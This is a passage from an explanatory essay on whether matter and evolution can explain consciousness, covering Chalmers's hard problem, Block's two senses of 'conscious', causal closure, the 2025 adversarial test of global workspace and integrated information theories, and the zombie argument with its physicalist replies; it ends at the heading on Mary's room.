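# Can Matter and Evolution Fully Explain Consciousness and Free Will? The Hard Problem and the Eliminativist Replies

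## What it would take to explain the mind by matter and evolution

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether the human mind is wholly the product of physical processes shaped by evolution. Most of the disagreement concerns consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as how a burn feels or coffee tastes, and free will, the power people seem to have to decide what they do. Materialism goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who held that only atoms and empty space exist. Many neuroscientists joined the debate around 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch urged their colleagues to look for the brain activity that accompanies experience. There is still no consensus. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness, many of them based on conflicting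 views about what exists.

### A hand on a hot pan

Someone takes hold of a pan without knowing that the handle is hot. The hand jerks back. The person feels a nasty, stinging, burning pain and says, "That hurt." The next evening, the same person looks at the stove, thinks for a second and puts on an oven glove.

An explanation of this episode has to cover the reflex, the report, the feeling and the decision about the glove. The reflex looks easiest, since a chain of causes from nerve endings in the skin to muscles in the arm would explain it. The report needs far more machinery, because the brain has to register the damage, classify it and drive the muscles of speech. Nobody has a complete explanation of that process, but it is fairly clear what kind of explanation it would be. The decision draws on memory and a comparison of options, and also raises the question of whether the choice was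 up to the person.

In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) describe an imaginary creature that has all the wiring needed to detect damage and pull away, and even exclaims that it hurt, but feels nothing. They doubt that such a creature ultimately makes sense. Still, most people can follow the description, and that is enough to put feeling on the list of things to explain, separately from the behaviour around it.

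### Two senses of "conscious"

The standard way of describing the feeling of experience comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), who proposed in *What is it like to be a bat?* that an organism is conscious if and only if there is "something it is like" to be that organism, for the organism itself. He picked bats because hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences, but they navigate by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks, which is unlike any human sense. A zoologist could learn everything about the bat's brain and still not know how the world seems to the bat.

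The philosopher Ned Block called this phenomenal consciousness ("experience" for short) and distinguished it from what he called access consciousness. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and could offer only rough synonyms and examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. The felt qualities themselves, like the sting of a burn or the look of red, are called phenomenal properties, or qualia.

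Block defines a state as access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states too.

The burn is conscious in both senses. It stings, and the person can also mention it, reason from it and plan around it. Because the two usually occur together, people shift from one sense to the other without noticing. Block's main example involves blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and insists on a guess, they can reliably say whether it was vertical or horizontal, but they do not use such information unprompted. From this, several writers had concluded that consciousness must serve to make information available for reasoning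 and action.

Block objected that blindsight patients appear to lack access as well as experience, so the missing access may account for everything they fail to do. Attributing any of those failures to the missing experience requires a further argument. To show that access and experience are different concepts, he imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge of a line pops into his head with no visual experience attached. No actual patient seems to be like this, so the example distinguishes the two concepts but leaves open whether they correspond to two different things in the brain. Fitch and colleagues also note that phenomenal and access consciousness may be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

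### What a finished explanation looks like

Philosophers of mind often return to the gene as an example of a complete explanation. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers says that to explain the gene, scientists had to find what stores hereditary information and transmits it from one generation to the next. They found that DNA does this, and once they could describe how, they had explained the gene. This is a reductive explanation, one that accounts for something wholly by more basic processes.

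We can test whether an explanation leaves anything out by asking whether someone who accepts all of it could still reasonably ask for more. Suppose a critic accepts the entire account of how DNA stores and transmits information, then complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene. The critic has misunderstood the word "gene". Being a gene means doing that job, so the account has already explained what the critic is asking about.

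Reflexes and reports fit the pattern, and so does access consciousness, which Block defined by what a state is ready to do. Chalmers guesses that the details will take a century or two of hard work, but he sees no obstacle in principle. He argues that the pattern breaks down for feeling, and he named the resulting puzzle the hard problem of consciousness. Nagel had already listed the gene among the analogies that do not carry over to the mind. But he thought it would be a mistake to conclude that feelings are not physical, and said only that nobody yet had any conception of how they could be.

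Fitch and colleagues are more hopeful, and they compare explaining consciousness to explaining life. A few centuries ago, many people thought that living things needed a divine spark. Biologists then found that life is a large collection of processes, each of which can be explained, and they no longer needed the spark. How much this comparison helps depends on whether pain, like life and genes, can be defined by what it does. If being in pain is just being in a state that does a certain job, neuroscience can in principle finish the explanation. But if the hurting is something besides the job, the gene method leaves it out at the first step, when the investigator writes down what the mechanism has to do.

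### Physicalism and causal closure

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates "wholly fixed by" with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of printed dots may be symmetrical or cluttered. The symmetry does not belong to any single dot, yet two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in their symmetry. Physicalists hold that the physical world fixes minds and law courts in the same way, so an exact copy of the physical world would include every pain in it.

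A physicalist does not have to identify pain with one kind of brain cell, since creatures with quite different bodies could feel pain. Also, believing that an exact physical copy of our world would contain all the same pains is not quite enough to make someone a physicalist. Some dualists believe this too, because they think feelings are a separate kind of thing that certain physical states necessarily bring with them.

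Causal closure is the narrower principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that needs no help from anything non-physical. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, gives the example of an arm moving. The muscle fibres contract because of electrochemical activity in the nerves, which results from activity in the motor cortex, which has earlier physical causes. Biology is not closed in this way, since biological events can have non-biological causes, such as the meteorite that helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. The clause "that has a cause" allows for quantum physics, in which some events are random. Even then, Papineau notes, prior physical causes fix the probabilities.

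Closure is an empirical finding that could have turned out false. Newton's physics allowed for special vital or mental forces inside living bodies, and even the nineteenth-century law of conservation of energy did not rule them out. According to Papineau, scientists were persuaded mostly by physiology and molecular biology. Researchers worked out in increasing detail what happens in nerves and cells and found no sign of anything beyond ordinary physical forces.

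Closure does not entail that everything is physical. Numbers, if they exist, may be non-physical and have no effects on matter, which is consistent with closure. Pain is harder to accommodate, because people take it to have effects. If nerve signals are enough to move the hand towards the glove, a non-physical pain seems to contribute nothing to the movement. Epiphenomenalists accept this. They think the brain produces experience, but that experience has no physical effects.

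### Design without a designer

The evolutionary half of the explanation starts from the apparent design of living things. The English clergyman William Paley took this as evidence of an intelligent maker, much as a watch is evidence of a watchmaker. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, credits Darwin with the decisive solution. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variations, and some inherited variations affect how many offspring an organism leaves.

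Suppose that some animals in a population pull away from heat slightly faster than the rest, and that their young inherit the quicker wiring. The quick ones suffer fewer wounds and leave more young, so the next generation contains more of them. After enough generations, with new variations appearing along the way, the population has a circuit that looks well engineered, though nobody planned it. Richard Dawkins called natural selection the blind watchmaker for this reason. As *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) explains, he was contrasting it with the makers of telescopes and watches, who have a purpose in mind before they start.

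The word "function" has two meanings. It can mean the causal role something plays now, as when a physiologist says that the function of the heart is to pump blood. Chalmers uses the word in this sense, which is the usual one in philosophy of mind. It can also mean evolutionary function, the effect for which selection favoured a trait in the past. The two can differ greatly. The ostrich's ancestors flew, and selection once favoured their wing feathers for flight, but an ostrich's feathers now help with temperature control or display.

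An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped organisms survive and reproduce. Flight feathers are an example, since their lopsided shape generates lift and their hollow shafts keep them light. A by-product is a trait that spread only because it came along with an adaptation.

The human chin is probably a by-product of other evolutionary changes. Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, measured 532 skulls with their jaws from 15 kinds of ape, including humans, and estimated the measurements of their common ancestors. They found that only three of nine jaw features related to the chin had changed under direct selection since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. The other six showed either no selection or the indirect effects of selection on something else. This fits the idea that chins appeared largely because the front teeth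 shrank and the skull changed shape as human ancestors began walking upright.

A by-product of evolution can still be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the large human brain is a by-product of selection on the ovaries, and large brains are useful whether or not the model is right. By-products can also acquire uses later. Whether consciousness is an adaptation remains an open question, and Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, warns biologists against simply assuming that it is. She allows that a complex trait that takes many resources to maintain is probably useful, but she finds no independent evidence yet that consciousness meets either condition.

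Proving that a mental trait is an adaptation would not explain what it consists of or how it works. Natural selection can explain why animals with hearts became common, but not what a heart consists of or how its contracting muscle moves blood. Someone could also know all the anatomy without knowing the history. The biologist Niko Tinbergen made this distinction standard, and Fitch and colleagues apply it to consciousness, though they add that answers to one kind of question should inform the other. A history of how pain helped animals avoid injury might be entirely correct and still not explain what the hurting of a burnt hand consists of. A complete explanation of the mind by matter and evolution needs both accounts, and they have to fit together.

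### The positions

Consciousness and free will belong in one discussion because both seem obvious from the inside and both are hard to find in a world where every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. They may still have different answers. Perhaps free will is only the ability to weigh reasons and act on them, which a mechanism could have, while experience cannot be defined by what it does. A person could then be a dualist about pain and still think that decisions are entirely physical.

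Chalmers's *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* sorts theories of consciousness into six classes, three that treat it as a physical process and three that do not. This section starts with a coarser division, in which the first three positions below concern experience and the last three concern the will.

- Dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical. Substance dualists believe in a non-physical mind; property dualists believe that a person is a physical thing with some non-physical properties.
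- Physicalist realists hold that phenomenal properties are real, and that they are physical or wholly fixed by the physical.
- Illusionists hold that experiences have no phenomenal properties and only seem to have them.
- Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.
- Libertarians, who have nothing to do with the political movement, hold that people have free will, that determinism would rule it out, and that determinism is therefore false.
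- Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make blame and credit truly deserved.

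## The hard problem of consciousness

Much of the present dispute between dualists and physicalists goes back to a 1995 journal article in which Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one, and argued that the usual methods of science could solve only the easy ones. Twenty-six commentaries followed, including ones by Francis Crick and Christof Koch and by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland. Chalmers replied to the commentaries in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*.

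### The easy problems

People use the word "consciousness" for many things, and most of them are things that a mind can do. Chalmers gave a list of phenomena that he thought science could explain:

- telling stimuli apart, sorting them and reacting to them
- bringing information together within one system
- reporting one's mental states
- having access to one's own internal states
- focusing attention
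- controlling behaviour deliberately
- being awake rather than asleep

He called these problems easy because researchers already know what a solution would look like. Each concerns a function, in the sense of a causal role, and explaining a function means finding a mechanism that performs it.

A creature can report its mental states, for example, if something inside it picks up information about those states and turns it into speech or another signal. To explain this ability, a scientist looks for the mechanism that does this. The explanation might be a wiring diagram of neurons or, more abstractly, a description of computations. Either is enough if the mechanism really would produce the reports.

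Once we have explained how the brain produces reports, there is nothing left to ask about reportability. Someone who said "you have shown how the brain produces reports, but not how its states are reportable" would be making the same mistake as a critic who accepts the whole story about DNA and still wants to know what makes it a gene. The same is true of wakefulness and learning. Being awake means, roughly, taking in information from the surroundings and using it to direct behaviour, and learning means changing one's behaviour in the light of new information, so explaining how the brain does these things explains wakefulness and learning. Chalmers admits that the point is close to trivial. Investigators know from the meaning of the word which function to look for, and they then find the mechanism that performs it.

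### The question that is left over

Suppose neuroscientists have completed this work for the person who grabbed the hot pan. They can trace the signal from the skin to the spinal cord and the brain. They know how the brain classified the damage, why the person's attention jumped to the hand, and what produced the words "That hurt." They can also predict that the person will use an oven glove next time.

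Chalmers thinks one can accept all of this and still ask why the processing hurt, rather than going on "in the dark" with no feeling at all. The question resembles the confused one about the gene, but he argues that it is not confused. "Hurting" means a way of feeling and, unlike "gene", does not seem to mean a thing that does a certain job. Nobody can tell from the word's meaning alone that whatever does the job must feel that way.

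The American philosopher Joseph Levine had already named this difficulty the explanatory gap in 1983. If we learn that heat is the motion of molecules, we can see why heat does what it does. If we learn that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, we may understand what pain does, but we still cannot see why the firing should feel the way pain feels. Levine concluded only that there is a gap in our understanding and allowed that pain might still be physical, whereas Chalmers goes further.

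Chalmers argues that explaining the role of experience would not automatically explain experience itself. He allows that experience may play an important role in thinking, and that studying this role might even lead someone to the idea that solves the problem. He also complains that writers on the subject often open with the mystery of subjective feeling and close with a theory of attention or verbal report, as though these were the same topic.

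### Structure and dynamics

So far, this point might apply only to the neuroscience of 1995. Chalmers wants a stronger result that would hold for any physical theory, and he argues for it roughly as follows.

1. A physical theory describes structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes over time.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, only further facts about structure and dynamics follow, including facts about which functions a system performs.
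3. Facts about experience are not merely facts about structure and dynamics.
4. So facts about experience do not follow from any purely physical theory.

The second premise is easiest to see in a case where physical explanation works. A physicist who knows enough about how water molecules attract and slide past one another can work out that water will flow and take the shape of a glass. Flowing is a matter of position and motion, so it follows from facts about the positions and motions of the molecules.

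If the argument is sound, a more exotic physical process will not explain consciousness. Penrose has proposed that the brain does something no algorithm could do. Others appeal to chaos or quantum mechanics. Chalmers attributes the popularity of quantum explanations to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", by which consciousness and quantum mechanics may have a common source because both are mysterious. Any of these processes might explain how people make random choices or have mathematical insights. But each still has a structure and a dynamics, and one can still ask why it comes with experience.

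Experience has some structure, and Chalmers accepts that neuroscience can explain it. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. So facts about the brain can explain how colours resemble and differ from one another. But he thinks this leaves out the quality of red itself. It makes sense to imagine two people whose colour experiences have exactly the same pattern of similarities, although one sees red where the other sees green.

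The argument depends mainly on its third premise. Chalmers supports it by saying that we can coherently conceive of any physical process happening without experience. Philosophers illustrate this idea with the zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that feels nothing. There is a large dispute over whether conceiving of such cases is enough to support the premise.

The argument also depends on a standard of explanation. Polger (2014), in *Review of David J. Chalmers, Constructing the World*, writes that many enthusiasts for the hard problem overlook the views it rests on, which concern philosophical method, what explanation and reduction require, and how concepts get their meaning. For Chalmers, a physical theory explains something only if the thing follows from the theory. Some physicalists reject this demand. They point out that scientists discovered by experiment that water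 is H2O, and that it would be odd to ask why water is H2O, as though it could have been something else. If pain is a brain state in the same way, the question "why does this brain state hurt?" may neither have nor need an answer. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this concedes the explanatory gap. He argued that nobody could derive the link between brain state and feeling from the laws of physics, so a theory would have to take the link as basic.

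### Experience as a basic feature of the world

Chalmers concluded that consciousness is within the reach of science, but that science has to take experience as fundamental. He found a precedent in nineteenth-century physics. After physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism by purely mechanical processes, James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electromagnetic charge and electromagnetic forces as new basic components of the world, with laws of their own. Physicists also have detailed theories of mass and space-time, though they do not explain either by anything simpler.

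On this view, experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge. Further laws, which Chalmers calls psychophysical, connect physical processes to experiences. These laws would not explain why experience exists at all, but physics does not explain why matter exists either. They would not interfere with physical laws, because Chalmers accepts that physics is a closed system. He named the position naturalistic dualism. It is a kind of dualism because it includes properties that are not part of physics, but it involves no soul and nothing supernatural.

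The comparison with Maxwell is weaker in one respect. Physicists accepted charge because it affects how things move, and they could measure the effect. If physics is closed, experience has no such effect, or at least none that anyone could detect by looking for movements physics fails to predict. Chalmers concedes that experience is not directly observable in experiments and that theories of it will always be more speculative than other scientific theories. Researchers would have to choose between theories of experience on grounds such as simplicity and fit with what people know from their own experience.

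Chalmers did propose some candidate laws. One of them says that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. To argue for it, he supposes the opposite, that a silicon copy of a brain, with a chip for every neuron and the same pattern of interactions, could see blue where the brain sees red. If the neurons were replaced with chips a few at a time, then somewhere along the way there would have to be two systems whose experiences differ although less than a tenth of their parts do. Both versions of the differing part could be built into one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue and back, yet the person would notice nothing and say nothing, because the two circuits work the same way. Chalmers finds this too far-fetched to believe, so he rejects the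 supposition.

The philosopher John Searle, among others, disagrees and thinks that consciousness depends on a particular biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes the related argument that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Chalmers thinks it is a law of nature that the right functional organisation brings experience with it. This doesn't mean that experience is nothing more than that organisation, since one could know everything about the organisation without being able to deduce the law.

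Chalmers's most speculative suggestion is that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. If that held for all information, even a thermostat might have some extremely simple experience. He described the suggestion as more of an idea than a theory.

### The comparison with vitalism

The comparison with life, which makes Fitch and colleagues hopeful, is also a common objection to the hard problem. Vitalists were wrong to think that living things must contain a vital spirit, or *élan vital*, and critics have often asked why Chalmers's case is any different.

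In a reply to Chalmers, Dennett imagined a vitalist who divides the problems of life into easy ones and a hard one, as Chalmers does with consciousness. The easy ones are reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair. Biologists solve them all, and the vitalist objects that they have said nothing about the really hard one, life itself. Dennett's answer is that no further problem exists, because once we know how an organism does all the things that living organisms do, we know what its being alive consists in. He suspected that the same is true of "experience itself", and that people mistake the sum of the easy problems for an extra one. Churchland similarly argued that if we cannot imagine how neurons could produce feeling, that is a fact about us and the current state of neuroscience, and we can infer little from it about how hard the problem will look to people who know more.

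Chalmers had anticipated the comparison with vitalism. He argues that the vitalists accepted that the functions of life, such as reproduction and complex adaptive behaviour, were what needed explaining, but doubted that physical mechanisms could perform them. The doubt disappeared when biochemists showed how molecules could do so. By contrast, someone who raises the hard problem grants from the outset that physical mechanisms can perform every function in the brain.

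He also argues that theorists introduced the vital spirit to explain what organisms do, so they could drop it once they had a better explanation. Pain, in his view, is one of the things a theory has to explain, not a hypothesis that someone introduced, so a theory that drops it no longer addresses the original question.

Critics answer that this begs the question, and they are partly right. The person with the burnt hand does not infer the pain. But a critic can accept "it hurts" as data and deny that the data include the further claim that the hurting is more than a functional state. That claim is a theory about pain. Chalmers needs it, because without it nothing is left to explain after the easy problems, and he cannot establish it just by pointing out that pain is undeniable. He believes it because the functions seem conceivable without the feeling.

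It is also not obvious that the vitalists' concept of life was as purely functional as Chalmers claims. Perhaps some of them felt that being alive was more than any set of activities, and the feeling faded as biology advanced. Something similar could happen with consciousness. Chalmers would say there is no reason to expect this, since physical explanation has so far succeeded only with the structure and observable behaviour of physical objects, and experience does not seem to be either. His critic still has to explain the persistent impression that a complete account of the functions leaves something out of consciousness, when most people no longer have that impression about life.

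### Two theories of the conscious brain

Chalmers's article uses a theory from neuroscience as a test case. Crick and Koch suggested in 1990 that the basis of consciousness was a rhythm in the cerebral cortex, with groups of neurons firing together between 35 and 75 times a second. The brain processes an object's colour and shape along separate pathways, and a shared rhythm might mark them as belonging together. Chalmers allowed that this could explain how the brain binds information into a single object and holds it in memory, but he asked why binding should feel like anything. Koch had told an interviewer in 1992 that it was better to leave subjective feelings aside for the moment and study something more tractable, such as visual awareness.

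Two other theories are now prominent. One is global workspace theory, which comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. He pictured the mind as many specialised processors that work unconsciously and share a kind of blackboard. Information becomes conscious when it reaches the blackboard, where all the processors can use it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed this into a theory of the brain called global neuronal workspace theory. In their version, a late and sudden amplification of activity, which they call ignition, broadcasts the information through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important. On this theory, when the pan burns the hand, information about the burn becomes conscious because it reaches the systems for speech, memory and planning all at once.

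The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory by starting from features of experience and asking what a physical system must be like to have them. The theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. A quantity called phi measures how much of this power would be lost if the network were treated as separate parts. According to the theory, the conscious part of the brain is the one where phi is highest. Tononi and his colleagues think, for anatomical reasons, that this part probably lies towards the back of the cortex, in what they call a hot zone.

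Chalmers objected in 1995 that global workspace theory explains why information is widely available but leaves open why available information is felt. Integrated information theory looks more like the kind of psychophysical law he proposed, since its defenders state which physical structure goes with which experience. Even if they turned out to be right, someone might still ask why the law holds.

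### The adversarial test of 2025

Researchers have seldom tested such theories against each other. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite a survey which found that only 7 per cent of experiments on theories of consciousness tested more than one theory, and that only 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the Cogitate Consortium's attempt to do better. Dehaene and Tononi helped to design the study, and both are co-authors, as are Koch and Chalmers. The rival camps agreed in advance on the predictions each theory would be held to and the criteria for passing or failing. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data.

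The study had 256 participants. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and shows where in the brain activity changes. Another 102 underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and is much better at showing when activity changes. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull, which give precise information about both place and time, but only at the electrode sites.

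Everyone did the same task. Pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols appeared one at a time, facing left, right or forwards, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants had to spot two targets, such as a certain face and a certain object. The other pictures required no response, although participants could see them clearly. This helped the team separate brain activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with doing the task.

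Dehaene's side expected to find the contents of experience in the prefrontal cortex. The results only partly supported this. A computer program using electrode recordings from that region could distinguish faces from objects about 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The same method succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time with recordings from the back of the brain. In the prefrontal electrode recordings and MRI scans, the team found no sign of which way a face was turned. MEG gave a weak signal, which may have leaked in from other regions. The team also found no trace in the prefrontal cortex of which particular face or object was shown.

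The worst result for workspace theory was that none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pattern its defenders had predicted, a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. They had expected both bursts because the workspace has to update whenever the content of experience changes. Many of the electrodes did respond when a picture appeared, and the same analysis found the double burst at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method is unlikely to be at fault. The theory's defenders had also predicted a brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas that specialise in faces or objects. The measure that everyone had agreed on did not show it, though a second, exploratory measure did.

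Integrated information theory did better on duration. Its defenders had predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did, and by the agreed criteria they were right. But the support was thin in places: only 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, though participants could presumably still see it. The defenders also correctly predicted that adding prefrontal data would not help the program identify what people saw. That result is equally compatible with workspace theory, in which the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it.

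The clearest failure for Tononi's theory was its prediction of sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, between the early visual areas and those that specialise in faces or objects. The team found only brief synchrony, at the wrong frequencies. The consortium called this the most direct challenge to the theory, according to which connections within the network are responsible for what a person experiences. One weakness of the analysis was that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

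### What the test can settle

The consortium declined to name a winner. Koch had bet Chalmers in 1998 that neuroscientists would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, the collaboration's results supported his concession.

An experiment like this can show that a proposed brain process does not behave as its supporters predicted. Dehaene's side now has to explain what in the brain registers that a picture has disappeared, if ignition does not. The core of each theory is harder to test. Nobody calculated phi for a human cortex, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could give up the claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and keep the mathematical or computational idea behind it. More detailed evidence may come from animals, in which researchers can record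 from single neurons more freely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

Another limitation is that the participants saw all the pictures clearly, so the study cannot compare seeing a picture with failing to see it, and the activity the team recorded might belong to visual processing in general. The team accepts this because they wanted to test predictions, and a theory's failure with large, clear pictures could not be blamed on a weak signal. To check that participants had consciously seen even the irrelevant pictures, the team ran a separate experiment with a surprise memory test. That is reasonable and typical of the field, since scientists find out about other people's experiences from what those people say,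 remember and do.

So such research can establish at most which brain processes accompany the experiences that people report or otherwise reveal. This would still be very useful, for example in helping doctors judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. But suppose workspace theory passed every test, and ignition turned out to occur exactly when people say they see something. That would explain experience if experience is simply the availability of information, but if Chalmers is right, we would have a correlation without an explanation of why ignition is felt.

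Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, agree that a successful theory of when information becomes globally available does not directly address felt experience. But they think the field has not justified a strong division between experience and access, because no measurement could ever establish a kind of consciousness separate from access. A follower of Chalmers would expect this limit, since on his view measurements of function do not detect experience, but a critic will see it as a reason to question whether the division is real.

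### Are functions enough?

The same disagreement has reached the debate about artificial intelligence. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Seth, Tononi and Ned Block distinguish consciousness from intelligence, which they define as doing things or performing functions. They conclude that AI running on silicon is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects that this definition settles the matter before anyone has done an experiment. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), he argues that if every measurable ability counts as intelligence, none can count as evidence of consciousness, although much of what is known about human consciousness comes from studying functions. On his blog, *The Elusive Self*, he suggests that the idea of a consciousness cut off from all behaviour and function may be abandoned, as *élan vital* was. Chalmers's position in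 1995 fits neither side neatly, because he held that functions do not explain experience, but also that a silicon system with the same functional organisation as a human brain would have the same experiences.

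## Two thought experiments against physicalism, and the replies

Chalmers's hard problem depends on the claim that any physical process could conceivably take place without experience. Some philosophers think this claim shows that physicalism is false, and not only that current explanations have a gap. They usually argue for this with one of two thought experiments, one about zombies, which are imagined physical duplicates of people that feel nothing, and the other about a scientist who has never seen colour.

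### Zombies

The zombie twin of the person who grabbed the hot pan says "That hurt" and reaches for an oven glove the next evening, though it has never felt anything. Chalmers doubts that the laws of nature allow zombies. The dispute is over whether zombies are possible in the broadest sense, which might also allow a universe with different laws.

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for a complete statement of the microphysical truths about the universe, down to the last particle, and Q for a truth about experience, such as the truth that someone is conscious. In its simplest form, his argument runs:

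1. We can conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Few philosophers deny that physicalism would be false if zombies were possible. Saul Kripke illustrated why by imagining God creating the world. If a world could match ours physically but differ in what its inhabitants feel, God would have had more work to do after settling the physical facts.

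A less strange example than a zombie would be enough, such as a possible physical duplicate who briefly sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background. Chalmers points out that this version avoids puzzles peculiar to zombies, such as the fact that they would insist they were conscious.

### Can anyone conceive of a zombie?

Chalmers calls something "conceivable", roughly, if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out by reasoning alone. A student may suppose that a difficult theorem is false without noticing the contradiction, which is hundreds of steps away. A perfect reasoner would find it, so the theorem's falsehood is not conceivable in the sense the argument requires.

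Dennett thought that zombies fail this test. In his view, people who claim to conceive of one underestimate the task. They picture something that acts normally and then add that it isn't conscious, without thinking through what its brain would have to do. A zombie's brain would keep track of its own states, form beliefs about them, remember the burn and dread the next one. Dennett thought a brain that did all this would have no separate consciousness to remove. He compared imagining a zombie to imagining someone who has lost their health while every part of their body works perfectly.

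Chalmers replies that a hidden contradiction would require a link between the concepts of physics, which are all about structure and dynamics, and the concept of experience. The only link he can find is the view that "conscious" simply means being in a state that does a certain job, and he thinks this gets the meaning wrong.

A critic might add that P is too long for anyone to have read, so nobody can say what a perfect reasoner would deduce from it. Chalmers would answer that the length makes no difference, since facts about structure and dynamics only ever entail more facts of the same kind. That seems right, but it means the zombie argument relies on his earlier premise that experience is not a matter of structure and dynamics. Someone who doubts that premise will probably also doubt that zombies are conceivable.

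Some physicalists run the zombie argument in reverse. They say we can conceive of a purely physical duplicate of a person that feels everything the person feels. If whatever we can conceive is possible, then such a creature is possible, and the physical facts about it are enough for experience. The same facts are then enough in our world too, so zombies are impossible. The two arguments cannot both be sound, so the dualist has to explain why zombies are still conceivable after ideal reflection and these creatures are not. That seems hard to do without first settling whether experience is physical.

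Dennett holds a minority position. When Chalmers and David Bourget surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 16 per cent said that zombies are inconceivable, 37 per cent that they are conceivable but impossible, and 24 per cent that they are possible.

### Water and pain

Philosophers who think that zombies are conceivable but impossible usually draw an analogy with water. Kripke argued that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else, because being H2O is what makes it water. It is therefore impossible that water is not H2O, but it is still conceivable, in the sense that reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Philosophers call "water is H2O" a necessary truth known a posteriori, meaning through experience.

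Physicalists who compare pain to water in this way are called a posteriori physicalists. They say that zombies seem to make sense only because we cannot deduce pain from neuroscience. If pain is a kind of brain activity, any creature with that activity has pain, so zombies could not exist even under different laws of nature.

Chalmers answers that people who imagine that water is not H2O might be picturing a planet where a different liquid, which philosophers call XYZ, fills the lakes and falls as rain. Such a planet is possible, and the only mistake is to call the liquid water. He thinks that in all the standard examples, people conceive of a possible world and then describe it wrongly. If the zombie case is similar, there is a possible world that matches our description of the zombie world, and the physicalist has to say what we have got wrong about it.

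Kripke explained why this is difficult. Something can look and taste like water without being water, and something other than molecular motion could cause the sensation of heat. But something is pain if and only if it feels like pain, so the physicalist cannot say that the zombies have pain that doesn't feel like pain.

Chalmers makes the argument precise by distinguishing two senses in which a sentence can be possible. If our own world turned out to be the one with XYZ in the lakes, we would have to say that water is not H2O, so "water is not H2O" is possible in what he calls the primary sense. But if we hold fixed that our water is H2O and treat the XYZ world only as a way things might have been, the sentence is false there, because that world's lakes contain no water. The second sense is the one that matters to physicalism. Chalmers argues that conceivability is a guide to the first sense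 and that, because of Kripke's point, the two senses coincide for words about experience.

They may differ for the words in P. Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever property makes things resist acceleration in our world, and in the imagined world a different property does this. Then the zombie world has the same structure as ours but is not a physical copy of it. Chalmers allows for this, so he concludes that physicalism is false unless Russellian monism is true. Russellian monism is the view that experience depends on an inner nature of matter that physics does not describe.

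Papineau has a different reply to Kripke. He agrees that the physicalist cannot treat pain like water, but thinks Kripke has misdescribed the intuition. To people who do not know that Cicero and Tully were the same man, it seems possible that Cicero was not Tully, simply because they think the two were different people. According to Papineau, zombies seem possible to us for a similar reason. We feel that pain isn't brain activity, rather than accepting that it is and then sensing that it might have been something else. That feeling could be wrong, as the belief about Cicero is, so on this account the physicalist has to explain why it is so strong.

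### Mary's room

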